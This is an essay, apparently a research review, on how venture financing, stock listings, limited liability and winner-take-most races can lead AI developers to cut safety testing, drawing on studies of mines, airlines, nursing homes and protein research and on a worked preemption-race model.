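How much preferred stock encourages risk depends on its terms and on the size of the company. With "convertible" preferred stock, investors must choose between getting their money back and taking an ordinary share of the proceeds. Broughman and Wansley concede that this can discourage risk when the likely sale price is near the point where investors would switch. The effect should also be weak at the largest developers. If a company has raised $50 billion and is worth $1 trillion, it would have to lose 95 percent of its value before the founders' shares became worthless.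 Preferred stock therefore better explains risk-taking at a young AI laboratory than at OpenAI.

### Early cash and soft landings

Preferred stock makes the gamble more rewarding for founders but also more frightening, so a nervous founder may refuse the money. Investors can make the risk easier to accept by buying some of the founder's shares before the company is sold or listed. In Broughman and Wansley's example, the founder would earn $30 million on average from the risky strategy but would accept a guaranteed $12.75 million instead. If investors agree to buy $2 million of the founder's shares after a successful first stage, the founder would want about $15.2 million guaranteed to give up the strategy. The founder's average payoff is still $30 million, and the agreement costs investors nothing on average.

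These sales have become common. A partner at a Silicon Valley law firm said in 2021 that half of early funding rounds included a sale by founders. Some larger private companies let other employees sell too, often at a price linked to the latest round. Employees waiting to sell have a personal reason to want that round to succeed, including those who might otherwise object to a rushed launch. After selling, they may find it easier to object because they can afford to resign. I know of no measurement of which effect is larger.

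Founders' jobs have become safer as well. A study from the mid-1990s found that 40 percent of founders who ran their companies lost that job within forty months. Among companies that first raised venture capital between 2004 and 2014, about 15 percent had replaced the founder with an outsider after four years. When a startup fails, its investors may persuade a larger company to hire the team, which lets the founders claim a success.

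Broughman and Wansley argue that investors also rarely sue founders, because other founders would then avoid them. Epstein's *Shining a Light on Founder Fraud and VC Litigation* cites newer research that found about 25 percent of active venture firms were involved in at least one lawsuit between 2014 and 2025. Litigation is therefore less unusual than it once seemed, but the figure doesn't show how often investors sued founders.

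A simpler explanation for this generosity is that so much money was available to startups that investors may have given up control just to win deals. Broughman and Wansley accept part of this, but ask why investors didn't simply offer a higher price. They answer that a higher price leaves founders owning more of a risky company, when founders want less risk. This argument rests on a hypothetical example that they deliberately made a close call, and they had to infer investors' private advice from public statements and from how startups behaved.

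Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist and co-founder of LinkedIn, publicly advises startups in a hurry to launch products that embarrass them, spend less on security and "let fires burn" unless the fires threaten the company's survival. But he accepts that synthetic biology needs tighter risk management. By that reasoning, a developer whose model could help someone build a weapon shouldn't follow the advice he gives to a social network.

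### Board influence

Investors on the board can push directly for a gamble, but they control fewer boards than they used to. In 2002, venture capitalists controlled 37.3 percent of startup boards after the first major funding round. By 2017, that share had fallen to 10.1 percent. Investors without a majority can still threaten to withhold money, and they can find allies among managers.

Good Technology, a mobile security company, shows how this works. In March 2015 it received an $825 million offer, which the board rejected because it expected a stock market listing to value the company at more than $1 billion. The company's results were then disappointing, and it was running short of cash. One director urged a sale, but a venture capitalist on the board refused to accept less than $1.5 billion. The chief executive, whose stock options would pay out only if the company sold at a high price,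 agreed with him. BlackBerry bought the company for $425 million six months after the original offer.

Shareholders sued, and the directors and their bank settled for $52 million. They could sue because the gamble had hurt them and directors owe shareholders a duty of loyalty. Even shareholders seldom win such cases, because the Delaware courts that handle most of them are reluctant to second-guess business strategy. People outside the company usually have to wait until it harms them and then sue for damages.

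### When outsiders bear the loss

Damages protect outsiders only if the company can pay. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they invested, but they don't owe the rest of the company's debts. In an invented example, a startup has two plans:

- The careful plan has a 60 percent chance of earning $100 million.
- The fast plan has a 5 percent chance of earning $3 billion, but adds a 10 percent chance of doing $1 billion of harm to outsiders.

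The startup can pay at most $100 million in damages.

| Average value | Careful plan | Fast plan |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before damages | $60m | $150m |
| Harm to outsiders | None | $100m |
| Damages the startup pays | None | $10m |
| Worth to the owners | $60m | $140m |
| Worth to society | $60m | $50m |

The owners prefer the fast plan by $80 million, although society would be $10 million better off with the careful one. If the startup had to pay for all the harm, the fast plan would be worth only $50 million to its owners, and they would choose the careful plan. They would switch to the careful plan only if they faced damages of more than $900 million.

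The size of the prize matters just as much. With damages capped at $100 million, the fast plan beats the careful one only if success is worth more than $1.4 billion. An investor who expects one firm to take the market and earn $3 billion will want the fast plan. If the same investor expected three firms to earn $1 billion each, and the startup's chances were unchanged, the careful plan would be worth more. Raising the expected prize is the most direct way a winner-take-most belief can make a dangerous plan attractive.

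The founder may still need persuading. Suppose the founder owns 20 percent and dislikes risk as much as the founder in Broughman and Wansley's example. Ignoring damages, this founder values the careful plan as much as a certain $7.2 million, and the fast plan as much as a certain $1.5 million. The fund offers $10 million for half of the founder's shares, on the understanding that the company will take the fast plan. The founder values that package at about $15 million and accepts. The fund pays $10 million for shares worth $14 million on average, and the people who might be harmed have no part in the deal.

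Limited liability matters less for ordinary accidents at a rich company. A developer worth $1 trillion can pay $1 billion in damages, so its owners have a financial reason to avoid such an accident if they expect a court to hold the company responsible. They have less reason to care whether a disaster costs $1 trillion or $10 trillion, because either would wipe out their investment. Early investors may also have sold their shares before the harm appears, as Broughman and Wansley point out.

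### Patient capital and quarterly reports

Some investors can wait for slow projects to pay off. In *Moonshots*, Wansley, a former general counsel of the self-driving car company nuTonomy, looked at projects that need billions of dollars and many years before anyone knows whether they work. Ordinary venture funds are a poor match for these projects because they typically last ten years and have to sell their investments by the end. Listed companies struggle too, because a manager who thinks a slow project will earn the most may choose a quicker one that looks better at the next review, for fear that shareholders will lose confidence before the slow one pays off.

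Wansley proposes a solution called the "venture carveout", a private company that combines an established corporate parent with outside investors and employee shareholders. General Motors was the parent of the self-driving company Cruise, which also raised money from Honda, Microsoft and others. General Motors wanted protection in case self-driving cars disrupted its main business, so it had a reason to tolerate setbacks. The outside investors could learn about confidential technical progress at board meetings and didn't have to judge Cruise by quarterly profits.

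Even patient investors can give up, however. Ford and Volkswagen closed their carveout, Argo, in October 2022, when Ford concluded that profitable self-driving would take much longer than expected. Carveouts also face some of the usual pressure to launch. They raise money in stages, their employees normally can't cash in their shares until a sale or listing, and SoftBank made part of its investment in Cruise depend on a milestone. Wansley was studying how companies could finance slow projects, not how they could protect the public. Patient investors remove one reason to rush, but if they expect a single winner, they may still want their company to be first.

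A stock market listing lets early investors sell and brings in shareholders who see results every quarter. Lawyers have debated for decades whether being listed makes companies short-sighted. Martin Lipton and Leo Strine, a former Delaware judge, argue that managers give up valuable long-term projects because they fear the market's reaction, especially that of activist hedge funds, which buy shares and press for changes. Lucian Bebchuk replies that protecting managers from shareholders encourages waste and excessive pay. Mark Roe points to companies such as Amazon and Alphabet, whose high share prices make sense only if investors are considering distant profits.

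Bebchuk and his colleagues studied about 2,000 interventions by activist funds and found no overall loss of shareholder value five years later. But other researchers found that companies targeted by such funds cut research spending. Wansley concludes that shareholder pressure may reduce waste but also stop some worthwhile projects, particularly those that produce little early evidence of success.

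Safety testing has a similar problem. Its cost and any delayed revenue appear in this quarter's accounts, while its main benefit may be that an accident never happens. That gives a listed developer some reason to economise on testing, though a serious accident could also hurt its share price. But the argument about short-termism is mostly about whether shareholders damage their own long-term returns. The owners in the invented example preferred the fast plan because other people would bear most of the harm, not because they were impatient. Bebchuk and Roe could therefore be right about short-termism, and the danger to outsiders would remain.

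### Founder control and public-benefit status

About 30 percent of venture-backed companies now list with dual-class shares, usually to give founders extra votes, up from less than 10 percent in the 1990s and 2000s. A founder with a majority of the votes can defeat an activist fund, and impatient shareholders can't fire him or her. But the founder can't make investors buy new shares. WeWork's founder, Adam Neumann, controlled the office-rental company, yet it had to abandon its listing in 2019.

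A founder with voting control can resist investors who push for a hasty launch, but can also overrule investors who want to prevent one, and may do so to win the race. Dyck and colleagues found that fraud is more common under founder-friendly contracts, which is a reason not to assume that a founder free of investor pressure will be more careful.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. This structure gives directors legal discretion to delay a profitable launch for safety, but it doesn't specify how much testing they must do. In Delaware, members of the public can't sue to enforce the balance. Shareholders can still elect new directors unless the company has given that power to someone else.

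The need for money can also change the safeguard itself. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, after the attorneys general of Delaware and California approved the change. According to The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*, the reorganization was framed as necessary to raise capital. Fortune (2026) reported that the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried thinks the reorganization left the underlying conflict unresolved.

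Fried and Reiter (2026) examine that conflict in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions from investors who want profit, but let guardians whom those investors didn't choose decide how much profit to give up for the mission. Fried and Reiter think this tension may be unmanageable, and say it can explain why Anthropic lets a large enough majority of investors remove its guardians. Guardians whom investors couldn't remove could refuse a launch that investors wanted, but the company would still need funding for its next training run.

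## Measured effects of financial pressure on safety in other industries

Economists have measured how financial pressure affects safety in factories, mines, airlines and nursing homes, where people get hurt often enough for researchers to count. Most of these studies find that some form of pressure leads to more injuries or deaths. But they cover three kinds of pressure, and investors who expect a winner-take-most market mainly create one of them.

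A company may neglect safety because it lacks the cash to pay for precautions, because it has enough cash but wants to hit this quarter's earnings target, or because coming first is worth so much that it hurries even with plenty of money and no deadline. A company can face all three pressures at once, but they lead to different predictions.

| Pressure | Which companies should be least safe | What extra cash should do |
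|---|---|---|
| Shortage of cash | Those with the least money | Make them safer |
| Earnings target | Those that can only just reach it | Help if it puts the target within easy reach |
| Very large prize | Those that would lose most by waiting, rich or poor | Little |

### Shortage of cash

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records from about 25,000 American workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them, for 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount) relative to its assets, its injury rate was 5.6 percent higher the next year. Bad management could cause both debt and injuries, so Cohn and Wardlaw also studied three events that changed some companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

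- In 2004, Congress temporarily let companies bring foreign profits home at a very low tax rate. Injuries fell at companies that had such profits.
- Credit dried up in 2007 and 2008. Injuries rose at companies with a lot of debt to repay at that moment.
- Oil rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to over $130 in 2008. As it rose, injuries fell in the non-oil businesses of companies that also produced oil.

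Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that a typical swing in cash flow changes injury rates by 8.4 to 11.9 percent. These figures are extrapolations, and the tax cut they studied lowered injuries by only about 2 percent. Each of their three tests also has a flaw. In the credit crisis test, injury trends in the two groups of companies already differed before the crisis. In the oil test, only 19 companies produced oil. In the tax test, the result was no longer statistically significant in one of their two models when they compared workplaces only within the same industry. The case for a real effect rests on three unrelated events producing results in the same direction.

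Airlines show a similar pattern. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American carriers between 1957 and 1986 and found that less profitable ones had more accidents and incidents, especially if they were small. This is a correlation, and a badly run airline might both lose money and have more accidents. In other research that Cohn and Wardlaw cite, Kini and colleagues found that companies with more debt were more likely to recall products. Filer and Golbe found the opposite for workplace safety, where inspectors recorded fewer violations at companies with more debt. But their sample was small, and they didn't follow the same companies as their debts changed.

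Lenders can also demand cost cuts. Loan contracts contain covenants, such as a promise to keep debt below a set level, and a company that breaks one gives its lenders more control. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplace safety got worse after such breaches and attributed this to lenders' pressure to reduce costs. But a company that breaks a covenant is often already in trouble, so it is hard to separate the effect of the lenders' demands from the effect of that trouble. The lenders' pressure resembles that of an investor who withholds the next instalment until a startup changes its plans.

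A well-funded frontier developer has little in common with the firms in Cohn and Wardlaw's sample. If Anthropic behaved like those firms, the money it raised around its listing should have made it safer. The results apply much better to developers that investors no longer want to fund. If winner-take-most expectations leave trailing companies short of cash, they might spend less on testing.

### Earnings targets

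Analysts publish forecasts of listed companies' earnings, and a company's share price can fall sharply when it misses one. EBay's shares fell 22 percent when its earnings for the last quarter of 2004 were one cent per share below the forecast. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared injuries at companies that met or just beat their forecasts with injuries at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. The sample contained 868 companies and 35,350 yearly workplace records, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017), a reprint of an article by the two researchers.

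Caskey and Ozel reported in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) that companies that just met their earnings forecasts had injury rates about 12 percent higher than other companies. OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* gives the rates as roughly one injured worker in 24, compared with one in 27. At the companies that just met forecasts, injuries were higher where employees produced more and where managers had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision. Caskey and Ozel did not directly measure safety spending. The higher injury rates may also reflect differences between companies, since one that always drives its workers hard may both meet more forecasts and injure more people.

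BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes similar evidence from Madsen's research on 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. For every 10 percent by which an airline's profits departed from its goal, in either direction, its chance of an accident was 7 percent lower. A shortage of cash can't explain why airlines far below their goal were safer than those close to it. The result is also hard to reconcile with Rose's finding that less profitable airlines had more accidents in an earlier period.

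For a developer that needs new money, a funding milestone could work like an earnings forecast. The developer would be most tempted to trim testing when that would be just enough to release the model on time, and less tempted when it was far ahead of schedule or certain to miss the deadline. But this temptation comes from the deadline and would exist even if investors expected five companies to prosper.

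Stock market scrutiny can also protect workers. In *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, Bradley, Mao and Zhang found lower injury rates at companies that more analysts followed. These companies invested more in safety and were more likely to tie the chief executive's pay to it. This result and Caskey and Ozel's could both be true, since analysts may make managers more careful in most quarters but more reckless when they are about to miss analysts' forecasts.

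Coal mines allow a more direct test of the effects of a stock market listing, because the same mine can pass from a private owner to a listed one. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) used records from 4,257 American mines. After a mine came under listed ownership, its output per hour rose by 13.2 percent. Violations that inspectors thought unlikely to cause an accident rose by nearly 57 percent, and deaths increased about fourfold relative to the sample average. The most obviously dangerous violations did not increase. Gilje and Wittry conclude that listed owners accepted more of the risks that seldom lead to an accident but are sometimes fatal.

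That finding is relevant to AI because the disasters that worry safety researchers are also unlikely in any given launch. But it rests on few companies, since only 68 of the 1,411 owners were ever listed, and listed companies may choose mines that they expect to run harder. The effect also appeared only in years when coal prices were falling. Gilje and Wittry's explanation is that shareholders can't easily tell bad luck from bad management, so managers take risks to keep results up when prices drop. Their motive is to avoid looking bad, which is nearly the opposite of trying to win a market.

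Telling shareholders about safety may reduce the harm that financial pressure does to it. Gilje and Wittry cite research by Christensen and colleagues on a US law that required listed companies to include mine safety records in their financial reports. Safety then improved at those companies' mines, and output per worker fell.

### Private equity in factories and nursing homes

Private equity funds buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them later at a profit. In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2021) found a lasting fall in injuries after funds bought listed American companies, although critics expect such owners to save on safety. Injuries per employee fell by 11.1 to 15.0 percent relative to the level before the buyout. The study covered buyouts between 1997 and 2007 and compared each workplace with up to five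 others of similar size in the same industry, over the four years before and after the sale.

Better record-keeping or worse reporting is unlikely to explain this, because government inspectors also found fewer violations. The new owners cut more staff at the safer workplaces, so they did not simply get rid of dangerous jobs. In interviews, executives described closer monitoring of daily operations. One former private equity executive said that funds sometimes planned for earnings to fall for two years while they invested, adding that "you don't have that luxury in a public environment".

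That remark suggests that these companies became safer because they no longer faced quarterly pressure from the stock market. In support of this, Cohn and colleagues found that injuries fell most at companies that many analysts had followed and whose shares had traded often. They found no change after buyouts of companies that were already private, although that sample was small. They call the explanation speculative, and it is hard to reconcile with Bradley and colleagues' finding that analysts make companies safer. The funds may also have picked companies that were about to improve. Safety improved less where the fund had borrowed more, which is consistent with the research on cash shortages.

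In nursing homes, by contrast, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* that private equity ownership raised patients' death rate by 11 percent. They followed 4.2 million patients who had short stays in for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017, and counted deaths during the stay or in the 90 days after it. Private equity funds bought 1,674 homes in that period. A simple before-and-after comparison shows an increase of only about 2 percent, because the homes began taking healthier patients after the sale.

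To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues relied on patients' tendency to choose a home near where they live. A patient who lives near a fund-owned home is more likely to go there than an equally ill patient who lives farther away, so a higher death rate among patients who live nearby is evidence that the home itself raises the risk of death. This method doesn't correct for how funds choose which homes to buy, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the homes funds passed over might have responded differently to being bought. They also found that nursing assistants spent 3 percent fewer hours per patient and that interest payments more than tripled, so a shortage of cash may be part of the cause.

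Other nursing-home studies found less evidence of harm. Gupta and colleagues cite a study of five chains in Ohio that found little sign of worse care, and two studies that found private equity homes did as well as others or better during the COVID-19 pandemic. Another study found that private equity owners increased nurse staffing where homes faced more competition and reduced it where they faced less. Competition may not improve AI safety in the same way, because a family can visit a nursing home and notice that it has too few nurses, while most users of an AI model have no way to check how long its developer tested it.

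The contrast between factories and nursing homes may exist because factory owners pay for more of the harm they cause. Injured workers cost their employer money through lost time, insurance and the higher wages that people want for dangerous work. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate the cost at nearly $99,000 per injury, though they warn that this is rough. In a nursing home, the government provides about three-quarters of the revenue and patients often can't judge the quality of care, so the owner loses less when care gets worse. Caskey and Ozel's results fit this explanation, because the link between earnings targets and injuries was weaker in states where injuries cost employers more. Much of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on outsiders, so an AI developer is more like a nursing home owner.

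Neither study involves companies competing for a very large prize. Nursing homes reportedly earn profits of only 1 or 2 percent of revenue, and a fund that buys one isn't counting on the home to dominate the market.

### When going faster is worth more

Metal mining is the closest comparison for the third pressure. When copper prices rise, a copper mine earns more and can afford better equipment. But each hour of digging is also worth more, so stopping for training or repairs costs more. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, tested which effect on safety is stronger, using changes in world metal prices that no single American mine could influence.

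A study of mines combined prices for 16 metals with quarterly mine records from 1983 to 2015. A 10 percent price rise led to about 1.5 percent more injuries per full-time worker and 1.3 percent more safety violations at routine inspections. The incentive to produce more therefore outweighed the benefit of having more cash to spend on safety.

Charles and colleagues separated the two effects by looking at companies that owned several mines. If a company owns a gold mine and a silver mine and the price of silver rises, the gold mine may receive some of the extra cash but has no new incentive to produce faster. A 10 percent rise in the prices of the metals that sister mines produced lowered a mine's injuries by about 0.2 percent. When the price of a mine's own metal rose, injuries increased about twice as much at mines with sister mines as at standalone mines, probably because mines with sister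 mines were less short of cash to begin with. That difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

So extra money made mines safer when it came without a reason to speed up production, but it didn't stop them from becoming more dangerous when faster production became more profitable. A well-funded AI developer that expects enormous profits from winning the market is in a similar position. Its funding removes the need to cut corners to save money, but it still has a reason to cut them to move faster.

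The injury figures are not entirely convincing. For each 10 percent increase in price, hours worked rose by 3.3 percent and injuries by only 1.4 percent. That seems to imply fewer injuries per hour, yet Charles and colleagues estimate a higher injury rate. The figures probably conflict because mines often report no injuries in a quarter, and the researchers' adjustment for those zeros makes the percentages hard to compare. Part of the estimated increase in the injury rate also came from inexperienced new workers. The violations are firmer evidence because inspectors found them on regular visits that did not depend on accidents. The violations also included more cases of serious negligence by the employer.

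Research on coal mines confirms that safety precautions can substantially reduce output. In *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues studied the period after a mine disaster raised concern about accidents at other mines in the same state. In the second year, accident rates at those mines fell by between 18 and 80 percent, while productivity fell by 11 percent. The lost output was worth about two and a half times the estimated value of avoiding the injuries and deaths. When precautions reduce output this much, managers have a strong reason to cut back on them whenever output becomes more valuable.

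A winner-take-most prize could have a larger effect than a high metal price. Injuries in the metal mines responded to the previous quarter's price but not to prices a year or more earlier, so the danger passed fairly quickly. A mine can also catch up on training when prices fall, but if a developer skips a test before launch, any later test comes after the public has started using the model. Mines that sell at a world price also aren't racing each other. A mine that stops for a month of repairs doesn't lose customers to its rivals, and its metal is still in the ground when work starts again.

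## How a first-mover prize shortens testing

An AI developer that delays a launch can lose customers to a rival, so its best launch date depends on when it expects the rival to launch. Economists call this a preemption race, in which each firm moves early to stop the other from moving first.

The standard analysis comes from Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*. Two firms can adopt the same technology, and each would profit from waiting a while, but neither can commit to a date. If going first is worth more than going second and one firm plans to adopt in June, the other does better by adopting in May, so the first has to consider April. The planned date keeps getting earlier until going first is worth no more than going second. Smirnov and Wait (2013), in *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, explain that the first firm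 then enters much earlier than a monopolist would, and that entering so early eliminates everything it could have gained by going first.

Fudenberg and Tirole's result has limits. With three or more firms, the payoffs from leading and following need not be equal. Two firms can also both wait and adopt late if the gain from going first is small enough, but a winner-take-most market makes that gain large.

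### A worked example

Two developers have similar products. After m months of testing, a launch fails with probability e^(−m/6). An untested product is therefore certain to fail, while six months of testing cuts the risk to 37 percent and twelve months cuts it to 14 percent. Each month of delay reduces the value of a launch by about 5 percent. A firm whose launch fails loses its share of the market, and we assume for now that no other firm gains it.

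A firm with no rival chooses m to make this as large as possible:

value = e^(−0.05m) × (1 − e^(−m/6))

The firm should stop testing when another month would lose as much in expected earnings through delay as it would gain through better reliability. That happens after 8.8 months, when the chance of failure has fallen to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 1/6), or 23 percent. If the market is worth $1 trillion today, the firm can expect to earn about $495 billion.

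Now suppose there is a rival, and the first firm to launch gets 70 percent of the market and the second 30 percent. If the first firm tests for the full 8.8 months, it expects $347 billion and the second expects $149 billion. But the second firm could launch after eight months and expect $346 billion, gaining nearly $200 billion by giving up less than a month of testing. The other firm then has the same reason to launch before eight months, and so on. The race ends at 1.6 months, when a launch fails 77 percent of the time and going first is worth $149 billion, the same as going second. The firm that goes second no longer has anyone to beat, so it tests for 8.8 months.

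The same rule gives the first launch date for any split. A leader whose share is a launches when a × value(m) equals (1 − a) × value(8.8).

| Split between first and second | Testing before the first launch | Chance that this launch fails | Expected value to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 8.8 months | 23% | $495bn |
| 55/45 | 4.1 months | 50% | $223bn |
| 70/30 | 1.6 months | 77% | $149bn |
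| 90/10 | About ten days | 94% | $50bn |

Even a slight advantage for the leader cuts testing by more than half. At a 90/10 split, the first prize is largest but the firms expect to earn the least, because failed launches waste most of the market's value. Both firms would gain from an agreement to test for longer, but each would have an incentive to break it.

The dependable result is that testing gets shorter as the split becomes more unequal. The 94 percent shouldn't be taken literally, because a real company would also worry about lawsuits and its other products, and so would test for longer.

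A developer's incentives depend on the market split that determines how much money it receives. Suppose customers would divide 55/45 between two developers, but investors expect 90/10 and price shares accordingly. A developer about to raise money then has a reason to hurry as though the split would be 90/10.

### Who gains when a launch fails

So far, the share that a failed firm loses has gone to no one. Suppose instead that the rival gets the whole market if the first launch fails. Going second is then much more attractive, because the second firm gets its 10 percent if the leader succeeds and everything if the leader fails. Neither firm now wants to launch after ten days, because a launch that early would almost certainly fail and leave the market to its rival. In the 90/10 case, the first launch comes after 3.1 months, with a 59 percent chance of failure.

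Testing lasts about nine times as long, even though the leader's prize hasn't changed. It also lasts longer than in the original 70/30 case, where the prize was much smaller, so who gains from a failure matters as much as the size of the prize. With a 70/30 split, the new assumption lengthens testing from 1.6 months to 4.8. With a 55/45 split, there is no longer a race, because going second is worth more than going first even if the leader tests for the full 8.8 months.

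A company's failure helps a rival if customers switch to that rival. When the self-driving company Cruise lost its permits in California, its rival Waymo kept operating there. But a failure can also be a bad sign for everyone using the same approach. Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti cite research finding that drug companies often abandon a project after a competitor with similar technology gives up, even though they now have less competition. AI developers train their models in broadly similar ways, so one model's dangerous failure could make customers doubt the others, and if a disaster shut down the whole industry, no rival would gain customers.

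If going second is attractive enough, firms may wait too long. In *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage*, Dai, Jiang and Wang (2022) studied markets where later entrants benefit from the first entrant's actions. In their model, each firm waits, hoping the other will go first, and both enter later than they should.

Dutta, Lach and Rustichini (1993) found in *Better Late than Early* that a race can end less wastefully when a product keeps improving before launch. One firm enters early with a poor product and has the market to itself for a while. The other keeps developing, launches a better product and earns more in total. In their main example, this happens when buyers differ enough in how much they care about quality. Firms still rush to be first if buyers are too alike or if the first firm can lock them in.

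By that test, latecomers should have a fairly good chance in the market for AI models, since tastes vary and many businesses switch easily. But a leading developer might be able to use its AI to make its technical lead permanent. Latecomers then couldn't win by offering something better, so rushing would be rational even without locked-in customers.

### What rivals know about each other

In the worked example, both firms know exactly how far along the other is, but real developers keep much of their progress secret. Hopenhayn and Squintani's *Preemption Games with Private Information* (2011) models firms whose innovations improve in random steps that only the firm itself can see. Each firm launches, or files for a patent, once its innovation is good enough. That standard falls over time, because a firm whose rival hasn't moved yet increasingly fears that the rival is about to.

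Secrecy still slows the race. If both firms can see each other's progress, each knows its rival would settle for a weaker innovation to avoid losing, so each lowers its own standard further. If progress is hidden, a firm can't tell whether its rival is nearly ready and has less reason to rush. Hopenhayn and Squintani conclude that firms become more eager to patent minor innovations when their results are likely to leak. Similarly, even a false rumor that a competitor will launch next week could shorten an AI developer's testing. Bobtcheff and Mariotti (2010), in *Potential Competition in Preemption Games*, also found that firms waste less of the prize through haste when they don't know whether they have a rival at all.

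A clear lead can also end a race. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that under some conditions even a tiny head start can keep rivals out. That depends on whether a trailing firm can leapfrog the leader. If it can't, it may as well give up, and the leader can take its time. AI developers have overtaken one another every few months, so a leader can't count on its rivals giving up.

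A developer that tests for longer doesn't necessarily make its rivals more careful. In the model in *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption*, testing means paying for information about whether a risky product will work, and the first firm to launch has an advantage. Depending on the firms' initial beliefs, more testing by one can lead the other to test more or less.

### Evidence from structural biology

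Scientists face a similar choice about when to publish. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) models researchers who have breakthroughs in private and decide how long to develop an idea before announcing it. Waiting improves the work but risks losing the credit to someone else. In the model, making researchers better at finding ideas affects the quality of what they publish differently from making them better at developing those ideas.

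In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) tested this kind of theory on structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A team fires X-rays at a crystal of the protein and builds a model that fits the resulting data. More work on the crystal and the model usually gives a more accurate structure. Journals require teams to deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records when each team collected its data and when it deposited the structure. The archive also calculates or checks several measures of accuracy, so a team can't exaggerate the quality of its work.

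Hill and Stein studied 20,434 structures, each the first of its protein. They estimated how valuable each project had looked beforehand by predicting its citations from facts that scientists already knew, such as the type of protein and how many papers had discussed it. Then they compared projects near the top of this scale (the 90th percentile) with projects near the bottom (the 10th). At ordinary university and company laboratories, the more valuable projects differed in three ways:

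- They were about 60 percent more likely to involve a race with another team. Roughly 10 percent did, against 6 percent of the less valuable ones.
- Teams finished them about two and a half months sooner, a reduction of 11 percent.
- Their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower, which is a large gap.

To test whether important proteins are just harder to work on, Hill and Stein adjusted for protein size, which strongly predicts difficulty. The results barely changed. They also looked at publicly funded "structural genomics" groups, which have less reason to care about being first because they aim to map as many kinds of protein as possible and publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. These groups spent slightly longer on valuable proteins, while ordinary laboratories spent less time on them. Quality fell as a protein's value rose in both kinds of laboratory, but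 more steeply in the ordinary ones.

If competition explains the difference between the groups, it made teams finish the valuable projects more than four months sooner and lowered their quality by 0.4 standard deviations. The 0.4 estimate is safer than 0.7 because it removes the effect of whatever makes valuable proteins harder for everyone. The evidence on quality is firmer than the evidence on speed. The archive's dates leave out the months teams spend growing crystals. And when Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, the difference in quality remained, but the difference in time was no longer statistically significant.

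They also ran an experiment in which 309 structural biologists imagined a project with promising early results. Those told that a competitor was unlikely expected to take 17 months to finish it, while those told that a competitor was almost certain expected to take 11. The second group planned only 3.4 percent fewer quality checks overall, though the drop was 5 to 10 percent for the most important ones, such as repeating the main experiment. Most of the time saved therefore didn't come from skipping the checks listed in the survey. The scientists may have planned to work harder or put other projects aside, much as an AI developer can hire more testers. But only about a tenth of those invited completed the survey, and people may be reluctant to admit that they would cut corners. A larger survey of 8,237 researchers in several fields gave broadly similar results.

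Doubling the value of the market in the launch-timing example changes nothing, because the rewards for first and second place both double. But in Hill and Stein's model, a more valuable project attracts more effort from competitors, which makes a race more likely and encourages everyone to hurry. Investors who expect AI to be enormously profitable could therefore shorten testing by funding more rivals, even if they expect those rivals to share the market fairly evenly.

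Structural biologists once had a custom for avoiding these races. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others usually left it alone to solve the structure. The custom died out as the field grew and fewer unsolved structures remained.

### How much coming first is worth

In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the same archive to measure the prize. They found 1,611 races in which competing teams had each deposited the same structure before any of them made it public. The losing teams' papers received 21 percent fewer citations, so in a two-team race the loser got 44 percent of the total. That is very far from winner-take-all and almost the same as the 55/45 split in the launch-timing example.

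Scientists believed the prize was much bigger than it was. In a survey, they expected the loser to get 59 percent fewer citations than the winner, which implies a split of about 71/29. They also put the chance of being beaten between submission and publication at 27 percent, when the actual figure was about 3 percent. In the launch-timing example, going from a 55/45 split to a 70/30 split reduces testing from 4.1 months to 1.6. If AI developers or their investors overestimate the value of leading by as much as these scientists did, developers could shorten testing more than the actual prize would justify.

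A strong reputation could also make up for coming second. Well-known laboratories received 65 percent of the citations when they beat obscure ones, but obscure laboratories received only 46 percent when they beat well-known ones. This suggests that an established company such as Google may lose less by launching late than a startup would.

Smirnov and Wait cite research by Tellis and Golder that found second-mover advantages in a range of markets. Google was not the first web search engine, and Facebook came after MySpace. Rasmusen and Yoon describe the choice Airbus and Boeing faced in the 1990s, when nobody knew whether airlines would prefer very large aircraft or smaller, faster ones. A firm that moved first might claim the market, but it would also show its rival what it had learned. Airbus built the giant A380 and stopped making it in 2021 for lack of orders.

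The record in AI is short and mixed. ChatGPT was the first chatbot to win a mass audience and is still very popular, which suggests that its early start helped. But Anthropic launched Claude later and has overtaken OpenAI among the American businesses that Ramp tracks. Latecomers that failed are easy to forget, so such cases can't show that waiting usually works, but they do show that coming second in AI has not meant getting 10 percent or less.

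### Where AI launches differ

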